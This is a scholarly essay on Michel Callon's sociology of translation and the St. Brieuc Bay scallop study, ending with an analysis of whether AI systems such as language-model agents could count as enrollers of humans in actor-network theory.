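# The sociology of translation and whether AI systems can enroll humans

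## The scallop study and its four moments

The sociology of translation is a method for studying power through translation, the process by which one actor redefines what others are and want, moves them, and comes to speak for them. The French sociologist Michel Callon (1986) set out the method in *Some elements of a sociology of translation* through one case, in which three marine biologists tried to bring scallops, fishermen and fellow scientists into a single project on the north coast of Brittany. The project ran into trouble, and Callon made that trouble part of the theory.

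The study is also an early statement of actor-network theory, the approach that Callon, Bruno Latour and John Law began. Sociologists who follow it describe humans and nonhumans in the same vocabulary and treat power as the result of the ties among them. Callon died in July 2025, and *Revisiting Critique* (Asdal and Doganova 2025) credits him with shaping the study of markets and the economy as well. In the scallop study, people recruit both humans and nonhumans. AI systems raise the reverse case, in which a nonhuman gets people to work for its ends. Whether the theory covers that case depends on what its terms mean.

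### The Bay, Brest and Japan

In the 1970s, French boats fished for scallops off the coast of Normandy, in the roadstead of Brest and in St. Brieuc Bay. Demand rose sharply at Christmas despite very high prices. The stock at Brest had almost disappeared, which Callon blames on starfish, a run of hard winters, and fishermen who dredged all year round. Scallops at St. Brieuc carry their coral, the colored roe, for only part of the year. The fishermen there believed that customers preferred scallops with coral, so they stopped fishing for about six months a year, which incidentally let the scallops breed. But Callon writes that catches were still falling steadily, and the fishermen's delegates feared that the Bay would lose its scallops as Brest had.

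Landings in the Bay fell and then rose again in the years before the project. *Perspectives de développement régional* (Nicolas, Morize and Rohan 1981), written for the local economic development committee, lists 8,500 tonnes for the 1969–70 season, 7,000 for 1971–72 and 12,000 for 1972–73, the highest figure in its table. The fleet meanwhile grew from 56 boats in 1962–63 to 466 in the late 1970s. People had good reason to worry about that many dredges, and later catches proved them right, but in 1972 the ruin of the Bay was still mostly a prediction, and the biologists' project drew much of its urgency from it.

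The hope came from Japan, where scallop production in Mutsu Bay had risen from 430 tonnes in 1963 to around 40,000 in 1972. In *Résultats préliminaires de l'expérience de collecte de naissain de coquille Saint-Jacques*, Buestel, Dao and Muller-Feuga attribute the rise to a method of collecting young scallops. When a scallop larva changes form, it attaches itself to a support with a tuft of threads (the byssus) and stays there for some months. Japanese growers hang a support inside a fine-meshed bag. The larva drifts in through the mesh, and by the time it lets go of the support, it has grown too big to get out. The growers then sow the young scallops on the seabed and harvest them two or three years later.

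According to Callon, three researchers from CNEXO, a French public body for the exploitation of the sea, discovered the technique on a voyage to Japan. (Buestel and colleagues name two people who brought the idea home, Muller-Feuga and J. Querellou, and only one of them signed their report, so the trio may be a slight simplification.) At a conference in Brest in 1972, scientists and delegates of the fishermen discussed whether cultivation could raise French production too. Nobody knew, because the Japanese scallop is a different species from the French one, *Pecten maximus*. The fishermen had seen only adults in their dredges, and biologists had taken little interest in the French scallop's early life. Callon builds his account around the question of whether *Pecten maximus* anchors itself when young.

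### Three rules for the observer

Callon wanted the case to correct a habit of his fellow sociologists of science. "For them Nature is uncertain but Society is not," he wrote. They had learned to stay neutral in scientific disputes, so they did not explain a winning theory by its truth, which was what the parties had been arguing about. But they explained the outcome by social class, professional interest or the norms of science, as though nobody could argue about those.

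Callon thinks this causes three problems. First, sociologists censor scientists who talk about society, though scientists do this all the time when they look for money and allies. Second, sociologists' explanations are no more certain than those of the natural sciences, because sociologists have never agreed on whether to explain society by classes or by norms. Third, they assume they know who the parties are and what each one wants, when that is often in dispute. Callon asks who could have said what the carmaker Renault really wanted when the French electricity company EDF announced that electric vehicles were bound to spread.

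Callon therefore adopts three rules. *Agnosticism* means that the observer takes no side on the science or on what the parties say about society or themselves, and does not fix an actor's identity while the parties are still negotiating it. *Generalized symmetry* means that the analyst describes humans and nonhumans in the same terms. David Bloor, a sociologist of science, had already asked for the same terms on both sides of a scientific controversy. Callon extends this demand to both society and nature, so he must be willing to use any word for a scallop that he uses for a fisherman. He claims no special validity for the vocabulary of translation, but he commits to using it throughout. *Free association* means that the observer follows the actors and records whatever links they make, without assuming a boundary between natural and social events beforehand.

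Callon uses the word "actor" as semioticians use *actant*, for anything, human or not, that has a part in an action. He denies in his notes that this credits scallops with motives. Collins and Yearley still attacked the paper, and Latour and Callon replied in *Don’t throw the Baby out with the Bath school!* (1992).

These rules let the observer choose which actor to follow, and Callon follows the three biologists. He calls them the *primum movens*, or first mover, and says that where they came from and why they act matters little. They are the enroller, the actor that does the translating, partly because Callon started his story with them. An observer who started with the funders or the fishermen's delegates might have found a different enroller.

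### Problematization

Callon divides translation into four moments, which overlap in practice. *Problematization* means defining other actors and their problems so that they need the definer's project. The biologists did it in the reports and articles they wrote after the trip. They named three parties besides themselves and gave each a rough character, a goal, and a reason why it could not reach the goal alone. In Callon's reconstruction it comes to this:

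| Actor | Goal | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Fishermen of St. Brieuc | A secure income over the long term | Their own pursuit of quick profit, which strips the Bay |
| Scientific colleagues | More knowledge of scallops | Nobody has observed the young in the sea |
| *Pecten maximus* | Survival and increase | Predators that destroy the larvae |
| The three biologists | More knowledge, and a restocked Bay | They do not know whether the larvae anchor |

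Callon writes that, whatever their motives, the parties must learn how scallops anchor and accept that an alliance around that question will benefit each of them. The biologists' research program is therefore the *obligatory passage point*, the step or place that others must go through to get what the definer says they want.

Problematization depends largely on what the biologists say the fishermen want. They posited an average fisherman, greedy now but aware of his long-term interest, and treated the others as copies of him. They did not invent that interest, since a fisherman probably does want there to be scallops in ten years. But he also wants to earn well this Christmas, and to problematize is to treat one of those wants as the one that counts. Callon stresses that at this stage the alliance exists only on paper, and any of the actors may still refuse it or define itself differently.

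### Interessement

*Interessement* means placing devices between an actor and the rivals who would define it differently. Callon derives the word from the Latin *inter-esse*, to be in between, and diagrams the process as a triangle. A interests B by cutting or weakening B's links to others, such as C, D and E, who may want B for their own purposes. This changes B, since what B is and wants partly results from the new tie to A. Almost anything can serve as a device. A may need force if B's other ties are strong, but a request may be enough if B already shares much of A's view.

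The device for the larvae was a towline. In July 1973 Buestel and colleagues put six towlines into the Bay. Each had six lines of ten collectors, and each collector was a fine-mesh bag, 70 by 40 centimeters, that the team had stuffed with nylon thread, straw, horsehair or broom. In the triangle, A is the team, B is the larvae, and C, D and E are the starfish that eat the larvae, the currents that sweep them away and the dredges that damage them. The gear physically separates B from the rest. The team is also betting that larvae of the French species attach to things. If they don't, the bags will stay empty however well they keep out starfish.

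The biologists tried to win over the humans with words. They met repeatedly with the fishermen's delegates, showed them curves of the declining stock, and played up the Japanese results. They told colleagues, at conferences and in print, that the literature contained nothing on scallops, an animal of growing economic importance. Callon considers machinery like the towline superfluous for these two groups. In hindsight, this looks like the weak spot of the enterprise. The bags physically kept starfish away from the larvae, but graphs shown to delegates put no such barrier between the fishermen and the Christmas market, and nothing in Callon's account of those meetings would have loosened that tie.

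### Enrollment

*Enrollment* is both the actors' acceptance of the roles the enroller offers them and the bargaining that leads to it. Interessement does not always produce it. Callon describes the fieldwork as the biologists' longest and most difficult negotiation, which he says they held with the scallops. In practice, the biologists varied the gear and counted what they found in it.

Buestel and colleagues reported that four of the six towlines began well, but that their fates then varied. Larvae settled better in the inner part of the Bay, where the tidal currents are weaker, though the team admitted that it had chosen the sites so that one boat could lift all six towlines in a day. The best depth was within five meters of the bottom. The straw, broom and horsehair in the bags packed down, which blocked the flow of water and slowed the animals' growth. In Callon's vocabulary, each of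 these findings is a term of the deal with the larvae, because the findings taught the biologists where to place the bags and what to fill them with.

Callon's English text lists "all sorts of parasites" among the experiment's troubles, which suggests marine organisms. Buestel and colleagues had written of *levées parasites*, stray haulings of the lines. Many visitors had shifted lines and tangled collectors, and the scallops reacted to the handling by letting go. The visitors were presumably people in boats. If so, some of the opposition that Callon lists alongside currents and starfish was human from the first summer, and the meetings with delegates had not kept these people away from the gear.

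The team had to convince its colleagues that it had collected enough young scallops to show that *Pecten maximus* anchors. By the time of the report, it had a little over 500 from St. Brieuc Bay and almost none from the roadstead of Brest. A well-placed collector in the Bay held about 40, while the Japanese had collected 200 per collector in their first year and 10,000 five years later. The team thought it could rule out the possibility that a few larvae had been caught by accident, and the audience agreed. But a biologist named Lucas, backed by two other participants, Lubet and Marteil, objected that others had published on the byssus long before and that the speakers were making too little of that work. Dao answered that people generally start talking once somebody has done the work. Lucas still called the talk a landmark in the cultivation of the species.

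Callon reads this as a transaction, in which the biologists acknowledge their predecessors and the colleagues accept the numbers. The scholars could also have been setting the record straight, with no bargain in mind. Either way, the exchange makes the passage point look a little less obligatory. Specialists already knew that young scallops attach themselves, but Marteil said they did not know how long the attachment lasts. The fishermen needed a way to catch young scallops by the million.

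The biologists enrolled the fishermen's delegates without difficulty. On Callon's account, the delegates watched like amused spectators and agreed in advance to whatever the specialists would conclude. The record of the discussion contains one small exception. When somebody asked whether the Brest stock was holding up, Dao, one of the scientists, left the answer to a representative of the fishermen, Didou, who said that it was. Dao then added that it was holding at a very low level, having dropped from 3,000 tonnes a year in the early 1950s to 200 from 1963.

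Callon describes several ways of enrolling actors: physical violence (against the predators), seduction, transaction, and consent without discussion. Consent without discussion took the least effort, but it left the biologists with almost no evidence of what the fishermen would do once there were scallops in the Bay worth taking.

### Mobilization

In *mobilization*, a few accepted representatives come to stand for a whole population, and one spokesman can then speak for it. Callon takes the word literally, as making mobile what was not mobile before. The team carried the collectors to its laboratory in Brest, then removed and counted the larvae while colleagues watched closely. It turned the counts into tables and curves, which it could show in a conference room without the scallops present.

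Callon compares counting scallop larvae to an election. Fishermen vote, and the tally produces a delegate who speaks for men who mostly stayed silent. Similarly, somebody counts the larvae that settle on nylon, and the count entitles three biologists to say what *Pecten maximus* does. Political scientists talk of spokesmen in the election and philosophers call the larval count induction, but Callon holds that both raise the same question of whether the masses will follow their representatives.

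Callon places the high point in an amphitheater at Brest in November 1974, with the scallops and the fishermen "on the side of the three researchers." But the talk he quotes in his notes comes from an October 1973 colloquium whose proceedings were published in 1974, so he may have confused the two dates.

The biologists' claim to speak for others rested on few representatives. About a hundred larvae stood for the whole stock by Callon's count, or about 500 by the team's own. Buestel and Dao estimate in *Aquaculture extensive de la coquille Saint-Jacques* that a kilo holds eight or nine adult scallops, so the 1972–73 catch alone came to roughly 100 million animals. A few delegates stood for the crews of nearly 400 boats, and the readers and conference-goers stood for a discipline. Science and politics both routinely rely on samples, and a sample of 500 can be good if the rest of the population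 resembles it. But Callon writes that to speak for others is to "first silence those in whose name we speak," and he adds in a note that the fishermen's support for their delegates amounted to not interrupting them.

### Dissidence

*Dissidence* is the refusal of actors to follow those who claimed to speak for them, and it happened twice in St. Brieuc Bay. When the biologists repeated the experiment in later years, the collectors stayed empty. Meanwhile, the scallops from the first successful collection were on the floor of the Bay, in an area enclosed by a concrete belt, growing toward the size at which they could breed and restock the grounds. One Christmas Eve, within two years of that collection, a crowd of fishermen went in and took them without notice or argument. The biologists' colleagues, their laboratory director, and the organizations that had agreed to pay for the work all grew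 skeptical.

Callon treats the empty bags and the fishermen's raid as the same kind of event, though one looks like a failed experiment and the other like a broken promise. In each case, somebody had spoken for a population on the strength of a few of its members, and the population then did something else. The biologists had relied on a hundred larvae to claim that *Pecten maximus* anchors, and on the fishermen's delegates to claim that the fishermen wanted to restock the Bay. Callon likens the outcome to union members greeting their negotiators' deal with silent indignation. He treats whether a spokesman is representative as a practical question, settled by whether those represented go along. He borrows the Italian pun *traduttore, traditore* (translator, traitor) to show how easily translation becomes betrayal.

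The parallel between the scallops' refusal and the fishermen's is a good account of what happened to the biologists' authority. If the observer may not decide in advance what the fishermen want or how scallops behave, then both refusals reopen a question that mobilization had closed. Both also do the same damage to the biologists, who can no longer speak for the scallops or the fishermen and expect people to believe them.

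It is less good as an account of the scallops. Callon writes of the "first (and only)" anchorages, but Buestel and Dao report collectors that each caught well over 200 young scallops in 1975 and 1976, with far poorer results in 1974, 1977 and 1978. Buestel, Dao and Lemarié (1979), in *Collecte de naissain de pectinidés en Bretagne*, found between 0 and 370 per collector in 1975, and had to discard the results from nearly half of the collectors on their larger towlines because the lines had been laid badly, the gear had moved or the bags had rubbed. The larvae therefore anchored in some years and hardly at all in others, which left intact the broad claim that the species anchors.

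Buestel and Dao attribute the bad years to the weather and a shortage of breeding adults, which they blame largely on fishing. If they are right, the two dissidences were connected as well as alike, because the boats that dredged up the adults helped leave the collectors empty. Callon's triangle could include this by treating the fishermen as one more rival for the scallops, but he describes the two dissidences side by side without connecting them.

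Unlike the larvae, the fishermen could also be asked again on different terms. Nicolas and colleagues describe an ongoing conflict between the long-term plan and the fishermen's immediate needs. But shortly before the 1978–79 season opened, the fishermen accepted a new closed zone on condition that somebody policed it and marked its edges clearly, and they respected it fairly well.

Callon's account ends with the biologists redesigning the collectors and campaigning to educate the fishermen. He does not think the decade was wasted, and notes that by 1984 the fishermen were earning about £25,000 a year for five hours' work a week, six months a year. The collecting fared worse. Cochard's *Etude sur la reproduction de la coquille Saint Jacques en milieu artificiel* (1983) put the Bay's annual catch at about 4,000 tonnes, a third of the 1972 figure, and judged that too few breeding adults remained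 to supply young for restocking. After those failures the French program turned to hatcheries, and had relied on them since 1982, according to Gérard's *Liste des publications et documents internes des programmes pluriannuels coquille Saint Jacques*. Anchorage in the open Bay was no longer an obligatory passage point. To judge by Les Echos' *La St Jacques de St Brieuc de la pénurie à l'abondance* (2024), the fishery has since recovered, under rules that rely much less on the fishermen's long-term interest. The season runs from October to April, with at most two days' fishing a week and no more than an hour on the grounds.

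## Can a nonhuman be the one that enrolls?

In St. Brieuc Bay, people did all the enrolling. Generalized symmetry uses the same vocabulary for humans and nonhumans, but it does not follow that both can do everything the vocabulary describes. Callon never asks whether a nonhuman could take the biologists' place, but his text and notes contain material for an argument that one could. Some parts of that argument are much stronger than others.

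### The argument from Callon's text

Callon uses "actor" in the sense of *actant*, so his list of actors goes beyond social entities. He contrasts this with the work of the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, who followed the social groups around a technology. For Callon, who the actors are and what they want is a hypothesis that some actors introduce and that later events weaken, confirm or change. He does not say that the actors who introduce it must be human.

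The triangle of interessement also leaves open what kind of entity can fill each position. Callon defines interessement as what "an entity (here the three researchers)" does to other actors, and the word "here" suggests that another study could put something else in the researchers' position. In a note, he declines to hypothesize about the nature or size of the entities labeled A, B, C and so on. They may be social classes that define one another, a father and son, or scallops and the researchers who interest them.

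He also cares little about the first mover's motives. If the analysis doesn't need the enroller's motives, it can presumably apply to an enroller that has none, or whose motives nobody can discover.

One nonhuman in the study already seems to do interessement. When the towlines ran into trouble, Callon writes, the starfish could break the tie between the biologists and the larvae "by also interesting B," where B is the larvae. Since A, the enroller, can be anything and its motives don't matter, it seems to follow from this example that a nonhuman can enroll others.

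### How well the premises hold

The premise about actants is true but proves little. The linguist A. J. Greimas, whose dictionary of semiotics Callon cites, sorted the parts in a story into roles such as subject, object, helper and opponent. A magic sword in a fairy tale is an actant, usually a helper. Calling something an actant means only that it has some part in the action, which need not be the enroller's part.

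Callon leaves A's position open but never puts a nonhuman in it. In his note on the triangle, researchers interest the scallops, which makes the scallops B. In the main text, A is always the three biologists.

He writes that the biologists' origins and reasons matter little "at this point of the investigation," but he adds that they also had to reveal what they were and what they wanted, because the problematization would otherwise have lacked support. They presented themselves as basic researchers who were impressed by what the Japanese had achieved and hoped to make the fishermen's lives easier. So the observer may ignore an enroller's real reasons, but the enroller has to give the other parties some reason, true or false. A nonhuman enroller would therefore need to give an account of itself that others could respond to, which a starfish cannot do, but it would not need a rich inner life.

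The passage about starfish is probably the worst evidence for a nonhuman enroller, though it looks like the best. Devices of interessement are supposed to impose and stabilize the identities that the enroller has given others in its problematization. A starfish has no plan in which the larvae have a role, and it builds no devices. It only eats the larvae. One could reply that being eaten gives a larva a new identity, as food, and certainly cuts its tie to the biologists. But then "interessement" would cover anything that takes one thing away from another, including a frost that kills a grower's tomatoes. The passage makes more sense as a remark about the biologists' difficulties, since the starfish were also after their larvae.

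Callon's two notes against anthropomorphism support this reading. In one, he writes that the reasons for the scallops' conduct, whether genes or a divine scheme, matter little, and that all that counts is how the actors in the story define it. People deem scallops to attach themselves, just as they deem fishermen to follow their short-term economic interests. He concludes, "They therefore act." In the other note, on currents and starfish, he grants that researchers sometimes talk as though such things had intentions. He writes that his own vocabulary lets him follow the researchers' struggle with these forces without taking a view about what the forces are.

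This makes it easy to qualify as an actor. A thing acts, in Callon's sense, if somebody in the story counts on it to do something, or worries that it will. The enroller is the actor that defines the others. If office workers talk about an AI system as a colleague, that may be enough to make the system an actor, but it isn't evidence that the system has recruited any of them.

No nonhuman in the study problematizes anything or recruits a human. Callon comes closest to describing one that does in his conclusion, where he writes that the larvae attracted the researchers to their terrain, because the team moved its collectors to where larvae settled best. The scallops on the floor of the Bay also attracted a crowd of fishermen one Christmas Eve. In both cases people went somewhere because of the animals, but the animals had not offered them a role.

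Callon's definition of translation explains why this falls short. He writes that to translate is to displace, but also to express in one's own language what others say and want, and why they act as they do. Scallops, starfish and currents can displace people, in the sense that people move because of them, but they can't express anything about people. Callon notices this difference when he writes about spokesmen. He thinks speaking for entities that lack articulate language is harder than speaking for humans and requires far more sophisticated devices, but he treats this as a practical difficulty rather than a difference in principle.

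The text therefore supports the view that a nonhuman could enroll others if it could both move them and put forward an account of what they want. In 1986 that condition ruled out nearly every nonhuman a sociologist was likely to study, with the partial exception of organizations.

### What a sociologist can know about a scallop

Even a conditional yes assumes that an observer can report what a nonhuman does. The sociologists Harry Collins and Steven Yearley doubted this. Their paper *Epistemological chicken* (1992) discussed the scallop study together with a paper by Latour on door closers. According to Latour and Callon, Collins and Yearley charged that the two papers brought back naturalism and technical determinism, which explain what people do by appealing to nature or machinery.

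Andrew Pickering (1993), in *The Mangle of Practice*, presents their objection as a dilemma. Suppose a sociologist writes that the larvae refused to anchor. If this means that biologists *reported* a refusal, the sociologist is studying a human account, as sociologists of science already did, and not the scallops. If it means that the larvae really did refuse, the sociologist is making a claim about marine life, which marine biologists have the instruments and concepts to judge. Either way, the sociologist contributes nothing of their own about scallops.

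The history of the Bay partly supports this objection. Callon could learn about the larvae only from the biologists, and where his account differs from their counts, as it does for the later anchorages, the counts are more reliable.

The exchange runs over several chapters of Pickering's edited volume *Science as Practice and Culture*. Latour and Callon replied that a shared vocabulary for people and things only keeps the analyst from assigning attributes such as intention before the study begins. It does not extend intentions to things or turn people into mechanisms. They did not deny that fishermen differ from scallops, but they wanted the analyst to trace how the differences arise and what maintains them instead of assuming them.

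In *After the individual in society*, Callon and Law (1997) restate the point more concretely. Conversations, texts, techniques and bodies differ, they write, but that is no reason to assume at the outset that some of them play no active part. They also observe that people have trouble drawing the line between human and nonhuman in practice, as with embryos, patients on life support, and the animals that courts put on trial in the eighteenth century. These cases show that the boundary is sometimes contested, but nobody at St. Brieuc disputed that the scallops were nonhuman.

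Pickering thinks that Latour and Callon escape the dilemma by retreating into semiotics, where an actor is a figure in a text and can easily pass from real thing to construct and back. He admits he is not very confident that he has understood them, and suspects that many of their critics and admirers haven't either. He proposes a different way out. When scientists build a new device, they do not know in advance what it will do. They find out by trying, and their confident explanations come afterward. So while the work is going on, the scientist is in no better position than the sociologist, who can watch what the device does and how people respond.

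The two sides seem to be arguing partly about different things. Latour and Callon defend a choice of words, while Collins and Yearley ask where the evidence comes from. A sociologist can use the same words for scallops and fishermen and still depend on biologists for every fact about scallops.

Whittle and Spicer (2008) later raised the objection in organization studies, in *Is Actor Network Theory Critique?* They argue that if artifacts do not speak for themselves, then humans must define an object's properties, and the supposedly nonhuman realm turns out to be social. Their example comes from Callon's work on the French electric car, in which he attributed the project's collapse partly to the failure of a catalyst in the fuel cells. In their view, this credits the catalyst with real, built-in properties, which the theory's followers say they avoid doing.

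A language model produces text in reply to text, and some of what it produces may describe what a person wants or propose what that person should do next. A sociologist can read the transcript as Callon read the biologists' reports, without an engineer to interpret it. The transcript shows the visible side of enrollment, meaning who offered what to whom and how they answered.

The transcript may not show what produced the system's sentences, including whether the system was steering toward some end before it wrote anything. The system's own statement about its purposes is one more sentence to explain. The sociologist again needs people with the right instruments, so Collins and Yearley's objection applies fully here. An observer can therefore have good evidence about whether an AI system made someone an offer, but little evidence about why.

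### Goals for a future that does not exist yet

Pickering agrees with Callon and Latour that nonhumans have agency. The historians Simon Schaffer and Steven Shapin objected that agency and intention go together. He disagreed, citing William Whewell, who wrote in 1841 that men, horses, water, wind or steam might all do the same piece of work. But Pickering does not treat humans and nonhumans symmetrically when it comes to intention. He finds that he cannot understand what scientists do without knowing what they intend, but he has never felt the need to ascribe intentions to things.

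His wording is narrower than the usual summary, that humans have goals and things do not. "We construct goals that refer to presently nonexistent future states," he writes, and then we try to bring those states about. He does contrast humans with nonhumans in general, but his examples of nonhumans are quarks, microbes, machine tools, DNA double helices and televisions. Of the last two, he writes that he can see no reason to suppose they organize their existence in this way. He doesn't argue that a nonhuman could not. As far as his reasoning goes, a nonhuman that did organize its activity around future states would be a counterexample he would have to consider.

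Elsewhere Pickering makes a stronger claim about Latour's 1987 discussion of "translating interests," in which one party gets others to see its project as the way to pursue their own interests. He thinks only intentional humans can do this, and only to other intentional humans, though he allows that Latour's earlier picture, a war of all against all, could fit nonhumans. If he is right, Callon's study cannot treat starfish as translating interests or larvae as having theirs translated. Callon could answer that he is describing what the biologists took the larvae to want. That would help with the larvae but not with a nonhuman enroller, which has to do the translating itself.

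Pickering's main case shows what he means by a goal. In the early 1950s the physicist Donald Glaser wanted a detector dense enough to catch rare events involving what physicists called strange particles. By 1952 he had built the first bubble chambers, in which charged particles leave trails of bubbles in a superheated liquid. Glaser hoped to use them on cosmic rays, because he wanted to work in peace and disliked the factory atmosphere of the big accelerators. But cosmic rays arrive at random, so he needed a trigger to expand the chamber at the right moment. He tried several, including one that responded to the sound of the liquid starting to boil, but none worked. He concluded that the tracks vanished before the chamber could expand, gave up on cosmic rays, and took his chamber to the accelerators.

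Pickering stresses that Glaser's goals changed when the equipment did not work as he had hoped. He holds that human goals emerge in the course of the work, just as the powers of machines do. He treats a goal as a working target that people replace when they get stuck.

A *language-model agent* is a program in which a language model chooses a step, carries it out with tools such as email or a web browser, and reads the result before choosing the next. Suppose somebody asks such an agent to get forty volunteers to a beach cleanup on Saturday. The agent drafts a plan, sends invitations, counts the replies, and tries a different invitation when only six people accept. Most of Pickering's wording fits as a description of this behavior, because the agent's steps refer to a state that does not exist yet, the cleanup with forty volunteers, and tend to bring it about.

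The word "construct" is harder to satisfy, because the user supplied the main goal and the agent supplied only the smaller goals under it. This is a real difference from Glaser, who decided for himself to save cosmic-ray physics, but the agent differs less from a junior colleague whom Glaser might have sent to fix the trigger. If intention also requires experience or some kind of commitment, the agent may well lack it, but Pickering states no such requirement. Someone who holds that only a being with experiences can have intentions should reject the agent as an intentional actor, but should still expect the volunteers to turn up.

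Pickering points to a second asymmetry: texts may have joint human and nonhuman authors, but only humans read them. He was thinking of laboratory instruments that draw curves, and the claim is now out of date. A language model takes in a letter and produces a reply that depends on the letter's content, which is reading in at least the sense that bargaining requires. If a volunteer writes back that they can't do Saturday but could do Sunday, the agent can offer Sunday.

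The best nonhuman candidate available in 1993 was much weaker. Pickering calls Malcolm Ashmore's attempt to attribute intentionality to a cat flap brave and amusing but not very persuasive.

### The scheming manager

Critics have also said that the theory models every actor as an ambitious manager, always collecting allies and outmaneuvering rivals. The language of Callon's scallop study fits this criticism, since his biologists lure, trap and corner the parties they want, and he writes of the "tricks" that accompany interessement.

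If the vocabulary makes anything it describes sound like a schemer, then calling an AI system an enroller will make it sound like one too, regardless of what it actually did. Anyone already worried about scheming AI systems would find the description convincing because of its wording rather than the system's behavior.

In *On recalling ANT* (actor-network theory), Latour (1999) acknowledges that critics have often attacked the theory's "managerial, engineering, Machiavellian, demiurgic character." He notes that others make the opposite complaint, that it dissolves humanity into a field of forces with no morality or psychology. He thinks both criticisms are mistaken, though he concedes that the hyphenated name "actor-network" invites them. He argues that being an actant is what provides actants with their actions, intentions and even morality, rather than something an actor does. He compares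 it to a cable television subscription. On this view, people and things become capable of strategy only by being connected to the right surroundings, and they can lose that capacity.

Callon and Law illustrate this with the director of a large British laboratory, an energetic and commanding man who travels to London to trade intelligence with people in power. They ask the reader to imagine him without his fax machine, telephones, secretary, email, or trains and planes to Brussels, and with staff who treat him as a porter. They think he would stop being a strategist. Once they give everything back, he sees from tables of staff hours that an important project is short of people, and he can act before it falls behind. He can do so only because scientists fill in time sheets and administrators check and code them. Callon and Law conclude that strategic action belongs to the whole arrangement.

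They are right about the director's capacity but less convincing about his wants. Without his fax machine, and with his staff ignoring him, he would presumably still want his laboratory back and might plan how to get it, though he would lack the means to carry out the plan. The thought experiment shows that effective strategy requires a network, but it leaves open whether wanting something does too.

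An AI system can do nothing without the computers, accounts and people around it, and this is a common reason to deny that it can enroll anyone. But the laboratory director is nearly as dependent, so if dependence on equipment and cooperation disqualifies the agent, it disqualifies him too. The director would still have aims of his own if he lost everything else, but the comparison doesn't show that the agent would. Without its tools, stored notes and instructions, the agent is a model that produces text when somebody runs it. Whether it has standing aims of its own depends on the particular model, and Callon and Law's argument doesn't help answer that.

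Latour's response explains where an actor's cunning comes from, but not why these studies so often follow cunning actors. Callon found a project because he chose to follow three people who had one. Whittle and Spicer notice something similar in later work, where even researchers who study resistance to a network tend to credit the resisters with a good deal of intention and rationality. Their accounts then have trouble with actions that disrupt a network without being aimed at it, and with the unintended effects of translation. An AI product could easily have such effects. People might reorganize their working day around a program that nobody, human or otherwise, designed for that purpose, and an observer using the vocabulary of enrollment would be tempted to look for a plan.

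Latour partly concedes this, admitting that the theory's vocabulary has sometimes made it harder for actors to describe the world in their own terms. He says it should have been even more limited. The practical lesson for an observer of AI is to describe what the system did in ordinary words first, and to call it enrollment only if that description fits the definition.

### Five candidates

We can use the definitions of the four moments to ask whether a candidate defines roles for others, places devices between them and rivals, adjusts its offer when they balk, and speaks for them afterward. The answers are quite different for a starfish, a speed bump, a firm, a scripted chatbot and a language-model agent.

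| Candidate | Defines others' roles | Sets devices against rivals | Adjusts its offer | Speaks for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starfish | No | No, though it takes larvae from the biologists | No, it makes no offer | No |
| Speed bump | No, its designers did | No, it is the device | No | No |
| Firm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scripted chatbot | Only roles its authors wrote | Only those its authors built in | Within prepared options | Only in prepared ways |
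| Language-model agent | Can | Can, given suitable tools | Can | Can make the claim |

The speed bump does change what people do. It gets a driver in a hurry to slow down outside a school, perhaps to protect the car's suspension. But road engineers decided that drivers should be slow there, and the bump cannot respond if drivers take another street. Callon and Law discuss a case from the political theorist Langdon Winner, which later writers have disputed. The planner Robert Moses is said to have built bridges over the parkway to Jones Beach too low for buses, to keep out Black New Yorkers who did not own cars. The bridges outlasted him, but they kept fewer people out as car ownership spread. Anyone who still wanted to exclude Black New Yorkers would have had to find another way, because the bridges could not find one themselves.

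Artifacts can also upset their makers' plans. Callon and Law describe the TSR2, a British military aircraft of the 1950s that planners wanted to operate without large air bases. Vertical takeoff would have helped, but the designs showed that an aircraft capable of it would be huge, have a limited range and burn an enormous amount of fuel. Callon and Law write that here the aircraft shaped the requirement. This is the kind of agency that Pickering allows to things, since the aircraft made the planners change their minds without proposing anything to them.

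The firm fits much better, and it is the closest example in Callon's own work of an enroller that is not a person. In 1970 the electricity company EDF announced the end of the internal combustion engine. According to Callon and Law, EDF held that drivers were ready to give up the charms of the motor car for something more functional, so it was clearly speaking for them. It also planned roles for carmakers, ministries and town councils. The project involved financial arrangements with Renault, council bylaws and environmental standards, any of which could help keep the parties in their roles. The car changed from version to version as the negotiations went on. Even so, the project soon began to fail.

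EDF's case shows that an enroller need not be an individual human, but not that it can do without humans, because people wrote EDF's announcements and did its bargaining. Callon and Law would reply that every actor mixes human and nonhuman parts, and that actors differ in whether their spokesperson takes human form. Their example of a nonhuman spokesperson is weak, however. They say that a finished electric car in a showroom represents the network behind it just as a union leader speaks for the workers. The car does stand in for its electrodes and bylaws, in that a buyer need not think about them, but it makes no claims, whereas a union leader makes claims that the workers can repudiate.

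A scripted chatbot, which picks from replies that people wrote in advance, is more like the speed bump than it looks. One on a parcel company's website might treat every visitor as a customer with one of three problems, and show the menu again if someone types a fourth. It can pass the totals on to head office, and a manager may then announce what customers want. The words are the chatbot's only in that they appear in its window, since somebody at the company defined the roles, the options and the categories it counts.

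The language-model agent differs from the scripted chatbot mostly in the third column. When a volunteer objects that the beach is too far away, the agent can find out where she lives, suggest that she share a car with a neighbor, and write to the neighbor. Nobody had to list the objection or the answer in advance. This is the kind of negotiation Callon's biologists held with the larvae. The agent can also define roles that no programmer listed, addressing one person as an organizer and another as a driver. With access to a calendar or a website, it can set up a sign-up form with a deadline, which competes with people's other plans for Saturday. It can tell the council that forty residents support the cleanup.

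The "can" in that row of the table refers only to what a candidate is able to do. An agent could do all four things and still enroll nobody, because enrollment in Callon's sense also requires that the others accept their roles. Speaking for people is especially easy, since anyone can claim to represent forty residents, but the residents settle whether the claim holds by turning up or staying at home. The developers' training also shapes which offers an agent will make, so the table does not establish whether the agent or its developer is the real enroller.

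### Permission and proof

The claim that the theory permits a nonhuman enroller is easy to confuse with the claim that a particular AI system is one.

There is a good case that a nonhuman can be the one that enrolls. Callon's definitions do not require A, the actor that enrolls, to be human, and he says explicitly that he makes no assumption about what A is. A is never a nonhuman in his own examples, however, and his definition of translation requires more than a starfish can do, though a system that produces language could in principle meet it. Pickering would object that translating interests requires intentions on both sides. But he gives no reason why a nonhuman could never have goals, so whether his objection rules out a particular system depends on the facts about that system.

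Latour insists that actor-network theory is a method and not a theory, a crude way of learning from actors without deciding in advance what they can do. The method allows an observer to treat an AI system as the one that enrolls others, but this is not evidence that any AI system does so.

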